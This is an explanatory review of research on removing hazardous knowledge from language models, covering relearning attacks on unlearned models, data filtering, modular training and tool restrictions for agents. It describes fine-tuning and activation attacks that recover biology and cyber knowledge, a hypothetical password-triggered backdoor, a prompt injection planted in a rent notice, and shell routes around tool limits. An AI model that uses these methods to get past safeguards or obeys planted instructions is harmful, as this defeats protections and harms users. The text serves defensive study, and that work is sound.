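Researchers call it benign relearning when a model recovers forgotten material after training on harmless data. Results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested that this works best when the data are close in topic to the forgotten material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with how BLUR compared training sets. The sets differed in size, and each model made one pass through its set, so some models received more training than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss the peak.

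When Yoon and colleagues gave every model the same number of steps and took its best score, most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, even the meaningless text "lorem ipsum" worked about as well as passages about the books. That result alone doesn't show that the models recovered facts, because the score measured how closely a model's wording matched the original model's answers, and stock phrases can raise that score.

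Their experiment with TOFU's invented authors is more convincing. They made Llama-2-7B forget ten authors and then asked it for each author's full name, given their place and date of birth. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name. They compared two kinds of retraining data. One contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions in the same form as the test questions, but about different authors.

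To measure how alike two sentences were, Yoon and colleagues used

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. The questions about different authors had an average similarity to the test questions of 0.45, compared with 0.23 for those about the same authors.

Retraining on questions about other authors consistently brought back more of the forgotten names than retraining on facts about the forgotten authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on those facts recovered none of the names, while retraining on other authors' names recovered them within a few steps. This is striking because the facts can include the forgotten names. For example, one training answer states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. The questions about other authors never mention him,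 and nobody could guess his full name from a birthplace and a date, so the name must have come from the model's weights.

Yoon and colleagues' explanation starts from the similar wording at the beginning of all the answers, such as "The full name of the author is". They compared how badly the model predicted this opening with how badly it predicted the name itself. As unlearning went on, the model's predictions of the opening got increasingly worse relative to its predictions of the name.

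A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters. The probability of a complete answer is

p(opening) × p(name, given the opening)

Suppose unlearning reduces the first factor, the probability of the opening, from 0.9 to 0.001 and leaves the second, the probability of the name after that opening, at 0.9. The probability of the whole answer is then 0.0009, so the model almost never gives the name. Training on other authors restores the first factor to 0.9 and raises the probability of the whole answer to 0.81, although no one has taught the model the name again.

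These results also complicate the explanation for the birthdays. The model had learned about TOFU's fictitious authors by fine-tuning too, yet their names came back after gradient ascent, so learning facts late is not enough to make them easy to remove. A shared sentence form is also not enough to bring facts back, since the birthday questions all had the same form and most of the answers stayed lost.

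As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that suppressing one opening would not be enough. Unlearning then impaired prediction of the names about as much as prediction of the surrounding words. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining did not bring back the names, and an average of scores on the retain set rose from 0.16 to 0.31. But the retraining data in this test still used the original form of question, which the rewording was meant to guard against. The remedy might work less well against an attacker who also varied the questions.

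### Four kinds of forgetting

Some treated models don't recover because the treatment has ruined them. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, a paper from the ICML 2026 conference, therefore classify forgetting by whether relearning reverses it and whether it is catastrophic, which means that it also destroys knowledge the model should keep. This gives four regimes:

| | Other knowledge survives | Other knowledge collapses |
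|---|---|---|
| Relearning restores the target | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Reversible, catastrophic |
| Relearning fails to restore it | Irreversible, non-catastrophic (the goal) | Irreversible, catastrophic |

Xu and colleagues applied 100 successive unlearning requests to Yi-6B, an open-weight model, to make it forget scientific abstracts and computer code. They used gradient ascent at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the weights, and then retrained the model on everything it was supposed to have forgotten. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9% on the material to be forgotten (the forget set) and 65.5% on the material to be kept (the retain set).

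| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set itself, so its recovered accuracy on that set is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived. Accuracy on the retain set is more informative because the retraining data didn't include it. At the two lower rates, it returned almost to its original level, so the model had apparently kept most of what it needed but lost the ability to use it. At the highest rate, the same retraining had almost no effect, and the model was useless for any purpose.

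In two cases, accuracy on the forget set was higher after relearning than it had been originally. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning material and then relearning it may strengthen a model's knowledge of it. Extra training on the same text is a simpler explanation.

They also measured how far the model's activations had moved, averaged over its layers. Before retraining, the distance for the forget set was about 10 to 12 at the two lower rates and 133 at the highest, so it could distinguish the recoverable models from the ruined one even though all three had very low accuracy.

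The desired regime was hard to reach. In the main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore a model's performance. Xu and colleagues then tried a method that changes only the most influential weights, and retrained on material from outside the forget set. Retraining on half of the retain set raised accuracy on the forgotten material from 37.8% to only 46.9%. In a run with stronger unlearning, retraining on unrelated data raised it from 27.8% to 31.5%.

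They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". "Seemingly" matters because these tests gave the attacker none of the forgotten material. Calling the forgetting non-catastrophic is generous, since unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by 9.6 points in the first case and 14.1 in the second.

### Internal change and recovery

It would be useful to know how much a model will relearn without having to retrain it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for a sign of this in how sensitive a model's predictions are to each of its weights. For weight i, they average the squared slope of the loss over a set of texts:

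Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

They then compare the list of these values before and after unlearning:

change = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

TRIAGE measures this change on three kinds of text. For RMU applied to Llama-3.1-8B, the change was 7.05% on the target material, 6.04% on closely related material that the model should keep, and 0.24% on general text. RMU therefore affected harmless biology and computing almost as much as the hazardous material.

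Ataee and Triantafillou then retrained 11 treated models and measured how much accuracy each regained on WMDP. Models with larger internal changes on the target tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030). A correlation of 1 would mean that the models fell in exactly the same order on both measures.

Differences between groups of models in the TRIAGE experiment explain most of the apparent conflict between this result and that of Xu and colleagues, who found the least recovery in the model whose activations had moved furthest. Three methods had barely changed the model, so it had forgotten almost nothing and had almost nothing to regain. RMU and four other methods had changed it mainly on the target and related material, and these models regained between 6 and 30 points. Three more methods had damaged the model's handling of all text, and these models regained at most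 about one point.

Much of the correlation may therefore come from whether a method had any effect at all. The third group regained so little because general damage had left its models unable to answer most questions. Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large internal change does not prove that knowledge was removed.

### A near-perfect score that did not last

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, present an unlearning method that does extremely well on standard tests. It trains the model to be uncertain about each token of the forgotten text, and stops once the uncertainty is high enough:

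L_forget = average of max(0, 0.7 · log V − H)

Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's prediction. The largest possible entropy is log V, so training stops acting on a token once its entropy reaches 70% of the maximum. BLADE also repairs knowledge in the retain set before each forgetting step.

On TOFU, a small Llama model treated with BLADE gave the correct answers about forgotten authors an average probability of 0.002 to 0.015, depending on how many authors it had to forget. A model never trained on those authors gave the same answers 0.12 to 0.17. On a combined score for forgetting and general usefulness, BLADE reached about 0.80, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for the model never trained on those authors.

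The treated model is meant to resemble one that was never trained on the topic, so a treated model that beats the never-trained one has overshot that goal. A model never trained on text about an author can still guess in a fluent sentence. BLADE's model sometimes produces strings that aren't language at all, and an attacker could infer from them that someone has treated the topic.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also trained the treated models on the forget set for a single pass. BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for PDU, the strongest competing method in many of their tests. Each figure comes from a single random seed. The fall doesn't show how much knowledge BLADE had left behind, because the retraining supplied the forgotten answers and there is no matching result for the never-trained model.

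BLADE's design is better evidence on that question than the test is. The method freezes all the original weights and puts every change into small added tables. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list as an advantage that switching off these tables leaves the original model intact. So as long as the tables stay separate, BLADE only blocks access to the knowledge, and anyone who has the files can lift the block without retraining.

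### When nothing comes back

A failed attempt to recover knowledge shows only that the attacks tried so far don't work. RepNoise withstood retraining until Deeb and Roger searched a wider range of retraining settings. Their test could also miss facts that a method hides one by one, as in the toy memory with a secret rule. A method could also train a model to recall hazardous facts only when a prompt contains a password. If that model also resisted fine-tuning, every relearning test might fail to recover the facts even though they all remained in the weights.

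Other checks can make a failure to recover facts through retraining more informative. The same test should recover facts that researchers have deliberately hidden in a similar model. A model never trained on the facts should score about as low after the same retraining, and the treated model should still be able to answer other questions. Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment meets these conditions fairly well, so it is reasonable to infer that the facts were removed, at least for two methods and one artificial dataset.

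Even then, the test can miss a small amount of remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger's accuracies come from two runs of 157 questions each, which gives a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. A model that had kept one fact in twenty and guessed the rest would score less than 4 points above chance, which the test could not reliably detect. Keeping that much hardly matters for birthdays, but it could be too much for knowledge of weapons.

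## Which methods come closest to removing knowledge?

The methods that come closest to removal keep the target material out of a model's weights from the start, or train new weights without it. Both take far more compute than ordinary unlearning, and they work better for facts than for broad skills such as hacking.

### The same outputs from different weights

Most unlearning methods train a model's outputs, so ideally the model would end up answering exactly like one that never saw the material. In the oracle-matching experiment mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues trained a model directly toward this ideal. Their language test used two models with 100 million parameters each. The oracle was trained on a billion tokens of English, and the reference model was trained on a billion tokens of Korean as well.

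They then trained the reference model to copy the oracle's predictions on both languages until almost no difference remained. They also trained a second student, initialized with random weights, to copy the same oracle. Finally, they fine-tuned both students and the oracle on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates.

The student previously trained on Korean relearned it quickly at every learning rate, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. Both had copied the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The same thing happened with arithmetic, where the unwanted capability was multiplication and division.

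A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its answer to an input x be

y = a · b · x

Here b stands for stored knowledge and a for a gate that lets it reach the output. At first a = 1 and b = 5, so the network outputs 5x. We then train it to copy a model that lacks the knowledge and always outputs 0. At the start of training, a changes five times as fast as b. Gradient descent in small steps ends at a = 0 and b ≈ 4.9, so the gate has closed but the stored knowledge has barely changed. A fresh network that learned to output 0 might instead have a = 0 and b = 0.1.

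Both networks now answer 0 to every input, so we can't tell them apart by prompting. But one training step towards the answer 5 for x = 1, with squared error and a learning rate of 0.01, changes a by 0.05 · b in each network. This raises the first network's answer to about 1.2 and the fresh network's to 0.0005.

### Copying a model into fresh weights

Anyone able to train an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with an ordinary unlearned model. They produced this model with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text. They then used pre-training text to distill the unlearned model into a network with random weights. This text can still include Korean, but the unlearned model's predictions on Korean text give the new network little to learn from.

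The distilled students relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Distillation also worked best in Kodama and colleagues' tiny networks.

Distillation works less well when the unlearned model still shows some of the capability. After RMU, the arithmetic model still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, and its accuracy on addition and subtraction was only 62%. After MaxEnt, the figures were 1.3% and 80%. The student distilled from the RMU model was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model.

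Distillation into random weights means training a whole network again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of replacing it, then repair it by distillation. They call this UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind that developers use to start a new network, α sets how far the weights move and β scales the noise. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the network is entirely random. Take a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, which the researchers used when they compared UNDO with other methods, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212.

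Most of that change is shrinkage, which by itself destroys nothing. Without noise, anyone could recover the unlearned model by dividing the weights by 1 − α, so any removal would have to happen during the repair, when training moves the shrunken weights to new values. A larger α leaves more of the network for the repair to rebuild, which may be why α affected robustness much more than β did.

The repair continues until the student regains 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the material it should keep, or has gone through the pre-training data once. More damage made the student more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. In the language test even α = 0.2 helped, while in arithmetic α had to reach about 0.55 to help. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the compute.

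That saving is modest, especially since the developer has already paid to train the original model. UNDO saves much more on labelling, since it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, while perfect filtering needs them for all of it. A developer who already plans to distil a model, as many do to make it cheaper to run, could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

These results come from models about 70 times smaller than O'Brien and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using α = 0.25 and no noise. It slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered about as good a trade-off. They attribute this to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. They may be right, but they have not tested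 a longer repair. Resetting layers, which resisted recovery in the image classifiers, also relies on rebuilding part of a network.

### Leaving the material out

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on a much larger scale, with language models of 6.9 billion parameters. Their filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and are kept without further checks. A small classifier then determines which of the remaining documents to remove. Because it processes so few documents, the classifier used less than 1% of the compute used for training.

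For the most heavily filtered model, the researchers used the blocklist without the classifier and removed every document it caught. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pre-training and 9.36% in the final part, which contains more instructive and specialised text. For a second model, they added the classifier in the final part only, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Both models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered model, and the researchers found no loss of ability outside biology.

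O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the target subject, for about 10,000 steps. They did this four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training small added sets of weights. Existing safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as the circuit-broken models.

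The same amount of unrelated training on Wikipedia, which undid circuit breaking in the opening case, restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. Related training has to teach them the subject, which takes a lot of text. Of all the results on large language models, these two together are the most consistent with removal.

The fine-tuning result has limits. O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. The attack's 305 million tokens are less than 0.1% of the 550 billion used to train the models. With enough suitable text, a filtered model would learn the subject as any other model does.

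Filtering did less well on multiple-choice questions. On the version of WMDP without the guessable questions, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one, but the circuit-broken models scored lower still. The order was the same when the prompt began with 16 example questions and answers. These scores don't show that circuit breaking removed more knowledge, because it disrupts a model's processing of any text about the subject, including questions the model could have answered by elimination. A filtered model processes those questions normally and can make an educated guess.

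The strongest attack on the filtered models changed their activations directly. O'Brien and colleagues searched for a single disturbance, applied at five layers, that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly. They then tested it on other questions. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the disturbance made the models better at guessing. If it had uncovered real knowledge, the separate ratings should have improved too.

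Applying circuit breaking to a filtered model gave more protection against both kinds of attack than filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had another language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the last part of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the benchmark. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess well.

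### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Filtering depends on finding the right documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier can catch 98% of hazardous documents only if more than half of what it flags is harmless. The model still learns from any hazardous document the classifier misses.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a model so that a developer can later delete what it learned about a target subject. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that examples on the target subject mainly affect a region of the model chosen in advance. The developer deletes that region after training.

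Shilov and colleagues' version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), sets aside a small part of every layer for the target subject. It treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as the target subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

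At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

SGTM can do better than filtering at handling the unlabelled text. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, missed examples of the subject also mostly change those weights, because they are the ones that respond to such text. Shilov and colleagues measured how much escapes by training a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target and 20% of the Spanish left unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, although it had seen 144 million unlabelled ones. Less than 1% of the information had escaped, whereas all of it would have with filtering.

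They then trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, with biology as the target, and retrained them on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The table shows how long each took to predict biology text as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
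| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM did as well as the stricter filter while letting the model learn from articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. But it made the model slightly worse at everything else, as if it had trained with 5% to 6% less compute, and a weaker model may relearn more slowly simply because it is weaker. To check this, Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general level. In the later stages of retraining, the SGTM model recovered about as fast as the one filtered for biology alone, which suggests that SGTM is roughly equal to that filter. The models were too small to produce meaningful scores on WMDP.

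Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the shared core, the other Es are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. One model can then serve a virologist with the virology module on and everyone else with it off. In tests with five such combinations, GRAM cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

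Roland and colleagues measure what a model knows about a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would give equally good predictions. In a test on children's stories, a model scored 0.99 on a topic with that topic's module switched on and 0.61 with it off. A model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65, because a model can learn a lot about one kind of story from all the others.

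In a test with an 800-million-parameter model and real papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, GRAM again came close to filtering, and it resisted retraining much better than unlearning did. This is slightly surprising, because GRAM doesn't confine a subject completely. In this test, each batch of sensitive text had a 50% chance of updating the core weights too. But the retraining used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, some 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' attack, so GRAM hasn't yet been tested against a comparable attack.

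Whether GRAM removes a capability depends on which copy of the model someone has. A provider that switches modules on and off for different customers keeps all of them in its files, so GRAM only blocks access, and a thief who took those files would have every capability. GRAM comes close to removing the virology capability for someone who receives a copy without that module.

### Aiming at the minor components

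All these methods require compute-heavy training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) aims to make ordinary unlearning last longer. The method starts from the principal components of a model's activations on the forget set, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones account for the rest.

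Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. The minor components recover much less. For a simplified, linear version of training, they derive the share of the change along component k that T steps of retraining reverse:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

where σₖ² is the variation along the component and c is a constant. Suppose c · T = 3. A component with a variation of 1 recovers 95% of the way, and one with a variation of 0.01 recovers only 3%.

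Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore subtracts the average direction and the top few components from each activation before calculating the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σₖ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

Here the vₖ are the directions to ignore, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ is how much of direction vₖ the activation contains. Training can then do damage only along the remaining directions. MCU works best when combined with two other techniques. MLP Breaking turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original directions, much as circuit breaking does, and CIR removes the most common directions from each weight update.

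A fair comparison requires models that have forgotten the same amount, because a model that has forgotten less also has less to recover. Xiao and colleagues therefore saved copies of their models throughout unlearning and compared copies with nearly the same accuracy. They used Deeb and Roger's test, with a fifth of the facts held out. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 64.0% on the biology questions.

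| Subject | Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking and CIR | 23.6% | 38.9% |
| Cybersecurity | With MCU added | 23.9% | 32.6% |
| Biology | MLP Breaking and CIR | 23.2% | 29.6% |
| Biology | With MCU added | 22.8% | 25.4% |

When models are compared at the same level of forgetting, those with MCU recover less on both subjects after retraining, and their biology score is then about what guessing would give. MCU hardly reduces general ability. In the main experiments, models with MCU scored 64.5% to 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original.

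The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The forget sets contain only 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, so the held-out fifths contain about 41 and 29 questions. The versions with MCU also needed more training steps to forget as much (208 instead of 96 in cybersecurity), which may have contributed to the result. MCU isn't always the best addition, either. A rival technique, sharpness-aware minimization, looks for weights that can change slightly with little effect. In the main cybersecurity experiment, it held the score after retraining to 28.5%, compared with 31.6% for MCU. In biology, MCU did better, with 26.4% compared with 31.4%.

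A more basic doubt is whether a relearning test can detect all the knowledge that remains in a model. Xiao and colleagues explain that dominant components carry what many texts have in common, while minor ones carry details specific to each text. Retraining on some facts gives the model no information about how to repair details that belong only to others. But the toy memory with a secret rule also disturbed each fact in its own way, and it passed a relearning test even though all its facts were intact. MCU deliberately shifts its changes towards the minor components, where the same thing could happen.

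Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack that trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on four fifths of the facts. After this attack, the MCU model scored only 28.7% on the remaining facts in cybersecurity and 28.0% in biology. They describe the attack as strictly stronger than ordinary retraining, but it recovered less in cybersecurity, so these low scores are weak evidence that the facts are gone. The attack also trains on some facts and tests others, so it has the same limitation. MCU makes relearning harder, but it is still unknown whether it removes more knowledge than earlier methods.

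### Facts, habits and skills

Even the best of these methods can only remove what a model learns from material that someone can identify. This is realistic for specialised facts, since few documents contain them, but much less so for a habit such as writing abusively. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies that filtered toxic and other harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on models from one of the studies, the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning any better.

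The earlier studies suggested that a model needs to know what harmful behaviour looks like to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to habits but not to precise knowledge. A model can be rude, or try to help with a crime, without any specialised information, so removing a small set of documents wouldn't prevent it from doing so. But it can't work out the details of a particular virus without that kind of information. This is a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results.

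Skills fall in between. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic oracle was slow to learn multiplication and division, even though it could already add and subtract. So filtering can keep a skill out of a small model if the related skills it still learns aren't enough to produce it. Hacking is much harder to filter out, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same abilities as writing and correcting programs.

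In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would extend what AI can do in cyberattacks.

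*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports results from Moonshot's own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. The released model, trained without the material that taught hacking most directly, solved 81% of the tasks. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The released model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3.

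The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A harder test might show a wider gap, because both versions scored near the top of this one. But the model still solved about four in five tasks, so it had not lost the ability to hack.

This doesn't prove that filtering fails for skills, because K3.1 Pro may not have been a clean test. Constantin describes the model as K3 with much more training, so it would have inherited whatever K3 had learned about hacking unless Moonshot had also filtered K3's original training data. General coding ability could also explain the high score, and the published figures can't distinguish the two explanations. To test whether filtering works for skills, Moonshot would have to train a model from scratch on code and text with no hacking material at any stage.

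The gap between facts and skills also affects how to read the GRAM results. Roland and colleagues tested cybersecurity by measuring how well a model predicts the text of research papers. A model could become much worse at that and still be good at finding flaws in software if it had learned to program.

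## Do tool restrictions take a capability away?

Moonshot tried to make a model worse at hacking by changing what it learned. A developer can instead limit what a model can act on, for instance by cutting its network connection. This removes any ability that only the missing tool provided, but it doesn't change the weights. The restriction fails if the model can get the same result with another tool it is allowed to use.

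### What the model has and what the tools add

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs a surrounding program, or harness, which lists the available tools in the prompt. The model writes a request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a web search and the words to look for. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and runs the model again. A model that works through a task this way is an agent. An agent's abilities depend on its weights, its tools and what those tools can reach. Search brings in text the model never saw in training, code execution lets it calculate exactly, file access lets it keep and read documents, and network access lets it affect other computers.

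*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models without search tools still answered 20% to 44% of questions correctly from memory on BrowseComp-Plus, an existing question set for search agents. On a new set about recent and obscure matters, also without search, every model scored below 2%.

As with the old set, a model can recall hazardous knowledge it picked up in training without any tools. Withholding documents probably achieves less as models grow. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models and found that all of them did much better when the prompt included a passage with the answer, but the larger models, which had memorised more, gained relatively less.

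A tool restriction neither removes knowledge from a model's weights nor blocks access to it, since the model can still write it out. The system completely loses any capability that only the tool supplied, but whoever controls the harness can restore it at once.

### Two principles from the 1970s

Security engineers were restricting programs long before AI agents existed. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. Two of those principles underlie most current restrictions on agents.

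Least privilege means that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In one of Saltzer and Schroeder's examples, an airline's booking clerk can make and cancel reservations, but only the staff who board a flight can also print its passenger list. The principle limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.

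Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". This applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. The system has to identify reliably who is making each request, and it can't rely on an old check after permissions have changed. Without complete mediation, a single unchecked route is enough to get round a carefully chosen set of privileges.

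Saltzer and Schroeder also advise listing what is permitted instead of what is forbidden. A mistake in a list of permissions usually stops someone from doing their work, and they complain. A mistake in a list of prohibitions leaves a route open, and it may go unnoticed because people don't try forbidden routes in normal use. It is also hard to prove that a system prevents all unauthorised use, because the proof would have to cover every possible threat, just as a proof that a capability has been removed would have to cover every possible attack on the model's weights.

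### Applying the principles to agents

Many agents are far from least privilege. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has the same access to all its tools, whether or not the current task needs them. Agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). It applies least privilege at five levels, which for an agent that pays bills would raise these questions:

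- Tool list: does the agent need a payment tool at all?
- Call: does the current step require a payment?
- Arguments: who should receive the money, and how much?
- Data: how much of the bank's reply should the model see?
- Delegation: if the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, what may that one do?

Several designs limit an agent's tools. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving an agent only the tools for its current step, so it can't send email during a step that doesn't involve email. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes adding high-risk tools only when the task requires them and the agent has authorisation.

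Other designs focus on checking an agent's interactions with data, tools and other agents. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) describes AgentSandbox, which checks every request for stored personal data and every message between an agent and the outside world. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) describes a system that tracks how information flows between agents and tools, so that it can block an agent that tries to do more than the user's task needs, including by getting another agent to act for it.

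The arguments an agent passes to a tool are harder to control than the list of tools it can use. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The agent has to change scheduled payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. But an attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker's account. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that only names tools has to allow both or block both.

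Sharma and colleagues took 97 harmless tasks, generated tool calls that the tasks didn't need, and asked five designs whether they would allow them. This exposes open routes that an agent might never try in an ordinary test. They measured

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls offered)

Leakage weights each action by its harm, so reading a calendar counts 1 and an irreversible payment to someone else counts 27. If a test offered one of each, a design that allowed only the reading would have a leakage of 1/28 (about 4%), and one that allowed only the payment would have a leakage of 27/28 (about 96%).

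The table shows the results when Sonnet 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, made the decisions or wrote the rules. The last two rows are reference points.

| Design | How it decides | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without it → with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | Predicts whether the user would permit each call | 8.1% | 96.1% | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where the data in each call came from | 9.0% | 70.0% | 86.6% → 64.9% |
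| Progent | Lists allowed tools and arguments, and updates the list during the task | 10.3% | 90.2% | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | Writes a set of permissions once for each task | 11.1% | 71.5% | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | Blocks calls that look irreversible, destructive or outside the user's environment | 30.1% | not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| List of tool names | Allows the tools that the task needs, with any arguments | 35.5% | 100% | not measured |
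| List of exact arguments | Allows only the arguments in the known solution | 0.2% | 91% | not measured |

The first four designs leak amounts too similar to rank, but their effects on task completion differ greatly. AC4A cut the share of completed tasks by 35 percentage points, while Progent didn't change it. Auto mode leaks clearly more, partly because it is designed to stop dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. The list of exact arguments shows that a rule can be both tight and usable, but Sharma and colleagues wrote it from the known solutions, which aren't available for a new task.

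The leakage figures also depend on what counts as unneeded, which in the rent task includes checking the account balance. Only 27% of the labels could be confirmed from the benchmark that supplied the tasks, and the rest follow from Sharma and colleagues' own rules.

### Another tool, the same result

Even a perfect check on one tool fails if the agent can get the same result with another. That other tool is usually the shell, which runs commands written as text. An agent can use the shell to start other programs, change files and connect to websites.

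In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list its 143 tools and sort them by ten kinds of effect. Takashita then worked out whether each effect would still be possible if a developer removed every tool that could produce it except the shell. Five would: writing files, starting programs, reaching the network, changing the code repository and reading stored secrets. The agent could not produce the other five, such as publishing something or messaging a person, because the shell didn't have the credentials they required, not because the tool list was shorter.

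Removing only the shell would achieve even less. It would eliminate one effect, reading secrets, because other tools could produce the remaining nine. In general,

effects lost = effects of the removed tool − effects that the remaining tools can still produce

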